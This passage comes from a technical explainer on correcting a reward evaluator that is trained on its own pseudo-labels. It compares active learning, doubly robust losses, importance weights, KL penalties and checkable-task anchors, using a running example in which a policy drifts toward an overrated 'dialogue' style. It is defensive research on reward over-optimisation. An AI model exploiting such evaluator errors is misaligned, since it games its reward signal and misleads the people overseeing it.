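The method's false-alarm rate was between 0% and 20% in simulations with no performative drift. It detected all but the weakest influence almost perfectly in two real datasets to which Gower-Winter and colleagues had added artificial feedback. It failed on a third, where only 0.17% of the examples belonged to one class, so it may also miss drift in rare styles. Detection also became harder when an ordinary classifier made some of the predictions, because that classifier soon brought the data to a state in which nothing more changed. An evaluator with a frozen error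 could leave its logs in the same state.

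## What keeps the evaluator tied to expert judgement?

An audit can show that the evaluator overrates dialogues, but it doesn't correct the error. To do that, developers can collect more expert labels, make better use of the ones they have, restrict the policy, or bring in another source of correct verdicts. The examples here assume that developers keep every expert label and replace all pseudo-labels each round, because old pseudo-labels slow correction.

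### Where to spend new expert labels

*Active learning* means choosing which examples to label so that a limited budget improves the model as much as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats it as a sequence of experiments in which developers use the current reward model to choose the next comparison. The classic rule is *uncertainty sampling*, in which developers send experts the outputs the model is least certain about. For an evaluator that predicts yes or no, these are the outputs with scores closest to ½. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the rule to Lewis and Gale in 1994.

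Suppose the developers in the running example can collect 200 more expert labels. The evaluator has ten expert labels on dialogues and scores dialogues at 0.70, although experts would approve only 30%. It correctly scores ordinary answers at 0.60. Each round adds 9,000 new logs with soft pseudo-labels. The last two columns show how many rounds it takes to halve the error on dialogues.

| Which 200 logs the experts label | New labels on dialogues | If dialogues are 10% of logs | If dialogues are 90% of logs |
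|---|---|---|---|
| The most uncertain | 0 | 63 | 562 |
| A random sample | 20 or 180 | 21 | 30 |
| Random dialogues, a high-scoring style with few labels | 200 | 3 | 27 |

Uncertainty sampling gives all 200 labels to ordinary answers, which already have 990, because their score of 0.60 is closer to ½ than the dialogues' 0.70. Ordinary answers score near ½ because experts disagree about them, and more labels won't change that. The dialogues' score is more confident but wrong, and confidence alone can't distinguish a mistake from a correct verdict. If hard pseudo-labels had pushed the dialogues' score to 0.99, experts would see dialogues last.

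Selecting dialogues for expert labelling helps most while they are still rare in the logs. Once they make up 90% of the logs, a random sample consists mostly of dialogues anyway, and the experts' labels must outweigh far more pseudo-labels.

The developers should choose the style by its score and its lack of labels, then draw dialogues from it at random. If experts saw only the highest-scoring dialogues, their approval rate might not apply to the rest. Targeting also requires knowing that the style exists, so it makes sense to spend part of the budget on random logs. With 50 random logs and 150 dialogues from the chosen style, the error halves in about four rounds instead of three. The 50 logs also have a 92% chance of including a given style that makes up 5% of the total. Before adding them to the training data, the developers can use them to audit the current evaluator with prediction-powered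 inference.

Collecting 200 labels at six minutes each would cost $10,000 at $500 an hour, the top rate for expert oncologists.

Some selection rules measure uncertainty differently. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trains a reward model with several prediction heads and selects solutions for labelling when the heads are unsure or disagree. Like the similar rule in Park and colleagues' robot experiments, this misses errors that all the heads share. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses the model's gradients to measure how far a new comparison differs from earlier training data. If the evaluator has a separate score for each style, the corresponding measure for a single answer is one over the square root of the number of labels on its style. This is 0.32 for dialogues and 0.03 for ordinary answers, so all 200 new labels would go to dialogues.

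Developers who adapted this rule to the loop would have to count only expert labels. If they also counted pseudo-labels, and dialogues made up 90% of the logs, dialogues would have 8,110 labels and ordinary answers 1,890, so the rule would select ordinary answers.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends choosing comparisons that cover varied kinds of answer and pair answers with moderately different scores. The paper reports strong results across several open language models. Preferring moderate differences makes sense when the scores are roughly right, but it could exclude an answer that the evaluator wrongly scores far above the other.

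Active learning may not beat random sampling when people supply the labels. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use labels from a program that knows the true reward. In a test with crowd-sourced labels, no active method beat its random counterpart, although none of the methods learned the preferences well. The paper's method assumes a single annotator, so disagreement between people may explain the result.

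The timing of the labels matters too. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) builds label selection into reinforcement learning, so labelling can continue as the model changes. Doing the same while retraining the evaluator would let experts see a new style from the policy before it becomes common in the logs.

### Cancelling the bias of pseudo-labels

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, change the training loss so that expert labels correct the average error of the pseudo-labels. Let ĥ be the evaluator that supplied the pseudo-labels, m the number of logs and n the number of expert-labelled outputs. The loss is

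(1/(m + n)) Σ_all ℓ(x, ĥ(x)) − (1/n) Σ_expert ℓ(x, ĥ(x)) + (1/n) Σ_expert ℓ(x, y).

The first sum covers all the outputs, using pseudo-labels even for those that experts have labelled. The second and third sums cover only the expert-labelled outputs. The second uses the pseudo-label, and the third uses the expert label y. Ordinary self-training has the same three terms but multiplies each by 1/(m + n), which makes the last two almost negligible when logs greatly outnumber expert labels.

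If the expert-labelled outputs are drawn at random from the same kinds of output as the logs, the first two terms are averages of the same quantity. With enough data they cancel, however bad the pseudo-labels are, leaving only the expert loss. If the pseudo-labels are perfect, the last two terms cancel instead, and the evaluator learns from all m + n outputs.

When the loss is squared error and all dialogues get a single score, the solution is the prediction-powered inference estimate. The average pseudo-label is 0.70 and the average error on the ten expert-labelled dialogues is 0.40, so the new score is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Ordinary self-training on the same ten labels and 900 logs gives 0.6956. The correction is immediate, but it relies on ten labels and has their standard error of 0.14.

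This calculation applies the loss to dialogues alone. The loss fails when applied to the whole dataset because the expert sample doesn't match the logs. Dialogues receive 1% of the expert labels but make up 9% of all outputs, so their score falls only to 0.656. If dialogues are 90% of the logs, the score falls only to 0.695.

In that case, we calculate that the loss also overcorrects ordinary answers, which receive 99% of the expert labels but make up only 19% of the outputs. If their score is 0.01 too high, it will be 0.04 too low after one round and 0.18 too high after two. A loss that removes bias in a single round can therefore make the loop unstable.

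When the logs and the expert sample contain different mixes of outputs, Zhu and colleagues weight the two expert terms and average the first term over the logs only. The weight for each type of output should be its share of the logs divided by its share of the expert sample. The paper's formula divides by this ratio instead of multiplying, apparently by mistake. If dialogues are 90% of the logs but 1% of the expert sample, each labelled dialogue gets a weight of 90 and each labelled ordinary answer about 0.1. On average, the loss is correct if either the weights or the pseudo-labels are correct.

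The theory also assumes that ĥ has not trained on the expert labels that correct it. The loop violates this assumption if it reuses those labels in every round. If a large evaluator has memorised them, its pseudo-labels on those outputs equal the expert labels, so the last two terms cancel and nothing corrects its errors on the logs. Developers can avoid this by using fresh labels or by splitting the labels between training and correction.

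Zhu and colleagues tested the loss on images. On a 100-class set with expert-style labels for 20% of the images, it was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary self-training. On a smaller version of the set, the two methods differed by less than a point. For object detection in driving scenes, the table shows average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many objects are found and how many detections are false.

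| Training | 1/16 of the labels | 1/4 of the labels | Traffic cones, 1/16 of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 11.2 | 25.7 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 11.6 | 28.4 | 4.0 |
| Doubly robust loss | 12.3 | 27.5 | 4.5 |

In one small but relevant case, ordinary self-training raised the detector's average performance across classes but made it worse at detecting traffic cones. The doubly robust loss avoided this decline.

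The loss takes little compute but can be unstable, so Zhu and colleagues introduce the correction gradually during training. One likely cause of the instability is the minus sign, because if the pseudo-label on an output is 1 and the expert label is 0, the cross-entropy loss falls without limit as the score approaches zero. A large network could lower its loss this way on a few labelled outputs without learning anything about others.

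### Reweighting old labels towards the current policy

Ackermann and colleagues use *importance weights* without pseudo-labels. They retrain the reward model on its original comparisons, giving each a weight of

π(winner) · π(loser) / (π₀(winner) · π₀(loser)),

where π is the probability of an answer under the current policy and π₀ its probability under the policy that wrote the data. The weights make the old dataset resemble comparisons between the current policy's answers, provided that people's preference between any two given answers stays the same.

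In the running example, suppose developers apply such weights to the expert labels and keep using pseudo-labels. When dialogues are 90% of the logs, the ten labelled dialogues count as 900. The expert weight is then 10% for both styles, and errors halve in about seven rounds. Without reweighting, errors on dialogues would take 562 rounds to halve. Reweighting requires no new labels.

The drawback is that a few labels now matter a great deal. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted labels contain about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight rises from 10 to 90, keeping the bound the same requires 81 times as many labels. Comparisons can make the problem worse because the weights of the two answers multiply. If each answer has become 90 times as likely,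 the pair gets a weight of 8,100.

If none of the 1,000 expert labels is on a dialogue, reweighting can't help at all, because there is nothing to reweight.

Ackermann and colleagues report large gains on summaries. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the policy trained with their method beat the reference answers 70.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% under standard training. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a large reward model as the judge, the rates were 79.8% and 64.9%.

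It is less clear that importance weighting caused these gains. To limit the effect of extreme weights, Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power of 0.001, so a comparison that has become a million times as likely gets at most 1.4% more weight. They tried powers up to 0.03, with one run each, and 0.001 gave the highest win rate. Retraining the reward model and letting the policy move further from its starting point may therefore explain much of the improvement.

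The method also requires the probability of every labelled answer under the policy that wrote it. Developers will have this for their own models' answers, but often not for answers written by people or other companies' models.

### Limiting the policy

Penalties on the policy are instead meant to keep its outputs where the evaluator is still accurate. The standard penalty grows with the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, and the choice of reference matters.

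Suppose the starting policy writes dialogues 10% of the time, the penalty strength τ is 0.1, and the evaluator scores dialogues 0.10 higher than ordinary answers. If the starting policy remains the reference, the share of dialogues rises to 23% and stays there. If each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, the penalty limits only the change within each round, and the share rises to 23%, 45%, 68%, 85% and 94% over five rounds.

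Even the fixed reference does not correct the evaluator. With dialogues at 23% of the logs, halving the error would take about 145 rounds, far fewer than 562 but far more than the three needed after 200 well-chosen labels. A fixed reference also restricts new styles that experts would like, because the penalty applies whether or not a change is good.

Recent experiments give mixed support for strict limits. Ackermann and colleagues got better results on summaries when they moved the reference to the previous stage's policy, even without a new reward model. Tuning the strength of the ordinary penalty also helped, but less than their full method. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the policy drifted away from the best output even though its objective penalised distance. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, found that restarting from the original policy in every round caused the least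 over-optimisation.

More frequent evaluator updates also limit the policy, because it changes less between them. However, Ackermann and colleagues got better policies by retraining the reward model after every 100,000 training samples than after every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect the cause is the *value function*, a part of the training algorithm that predicts future reward, because it restarts with each new reward model and is inaccurate at first. The result may therefore reflect the harm done by restarting more than it reflects how often the evaluator should be retrained. With pseudo-labels, frequent retraining would have a further disadvantage, because each update adds little outside information.

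Developers can also make the policy cautious where several evaluators disagree, for instance by using the lowest of their scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes using uncertainty this way to reduce over-optimisation, but notes that most studies test only one method of estimating uncertainty. Its results suggest that many earlier projects would have done better to start from models already tuned as reward models.

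Pseudo-labels can remove the disagreement that this method depends on. Suppose three evaluators score dialogues at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that the lowest score gives the policy little incentive to write them. If all three retrain on the average of their soft labels, each will score the dialogues at about 0.70. One round removes the disagreement but leaves the average error at 0.40. Training each evaluator on its own pseudo-labels would preserve the disagreement for longer, but would require labelling the logs three times.

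### Checkable tasks as an anchor

An *anchor* is information that keeps entering the evaluator's training and doesn't depend on the evaluator. Examples include expert labels, the answer to a mathematics problem and the result of running a program. The last two are much cheaper to obtain for each new output than expert labels.

A large language model released in 2025 judged its own answers, and its developers used problems with checkable answers to keep that judgement up to date. After initial training on preference data, the model compared its answers to open-ended requests in pairs, using written criteria. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept training it as a judge on its latest attempts at the checkable problems. They argue that the improvement in judging carries over to tasks without checkable answers. They report broad gains, including in creative writing, but these came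 from the whole training process, so they don't show how much the checkable problems contributed.

There is better evidence that a judge can improve in fields where answers can be checked. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains one model to solve problems and criticise each step of its reasoning. Adding a reward for the criticism raised the share of faulty steps the model detected from 31.6% to 57.3%. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the faulty steps, and it agreed with the known results about 90% of the time on a subset of final answers. However, using the criticism as an additional reward for solving problems did not produce robust gains.

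This skill is harder to transfer to matters of judgement. A judge trained on mathematics might learn to check whether each claim follows from the last, which would also help with a legal argument. But it might equally learn that long answers with numbered steps are usually right. Tests by Razin and colleagues give reason for caution, because the reward models that were most robust to rewording had no such advantage on a new subject.

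A small influence in each retraining can have a large effect over repeated retraining. Suppose that checkable tasks contribute 5% of the score for dialogues each time, and that the evaluator learns from them to score dialogues at 0.80. With ten expert labels and 8,100 logs, the score for dialogues settles at 0.79, although experts would approve only 30% of them. If the evaluator instead learned the correct score of 0.30 from the checkable tasks, the score would settle at 0.30. The checkable results are independent of the evaluator in both cases, but they are informative about dialogues only in the second.

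To test directly whether training on checkable tasks transfers to open-ended answers, developers could train two copies of an evaluator, only one of them on checkable tasks, and compare both with expert verdicts on open-ended answers. If the two copies disagree on 20% of the answers, 200 expert labels would be enough to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about six percentage points.

Where no check exists, some developers use another model instead. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic whose feedback another model uses to revise its answers, and a judge model scores the revisions. One version of the reward is 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if it is about equal and 0 if it is worse. A judge like this can provide a stable signal if it never trains on the loop's data. But if it scores dialogues at 0.60 and supplies the only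 outside labels, Hardt's result implies that the evaluator will settle at 0.60, even if experts would score the dialogues differently.

### New information or more time

The next table applies these measures to the running example. Dialogues make up 90% of the logs, except where a penalty holds them at 23%. The score for dialogues starts at 0.70, and experts would approve 30% of them.

| Measure | Expert labels on dialogues | Score after 20 rounds |
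|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.69 |
| Penalty with a fixed reference policy | 10 | 0.66 |
| 200 labels on uncertain logs | 10 | 0.69 |
| 200 labels on random logs | 190 | 0.55 |
| 200 labels on random dialogues | 210 | 0.54 |
| Importance weights, no new labels | 10 | 0.35 |
| Doubly robust loss with importance weights, no new labels | 10 | 0.30 |
| 200 labels on random dialogues, with importance weights | 210 | 0.33 |
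| Checkable tasks with 5% influence | 10 | 0.44 if they imply 0.30, 0.76 if they imply 0.80 |

New expert labels add independent information about dialogues. Checkable tasks also add it if what the evaluator learns from them applies to dialogues. A penalty on the policy adds no such information and only slows the growth of dialogues, which gives developers more time to collect labels. Caution where evaluators disagree doesn't add independent information either, nor does foresighted policy optimisation when the evaluator supplies the labels.

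Importance weights and the doubly robust loss add no information either, but they make the evaluator follow its existing expert labels much more closely. Their scores look best in the table partly because experts happened to approve exactly three of the first ten dialogues. If experts would approve 30% of all dialogues, a sample of ten has a 15% chance of containing five or more approved ones. With such a sample, both methods would lead the evaluator to a score of 0.50 or higher, and only more labels could reveal the mistake.
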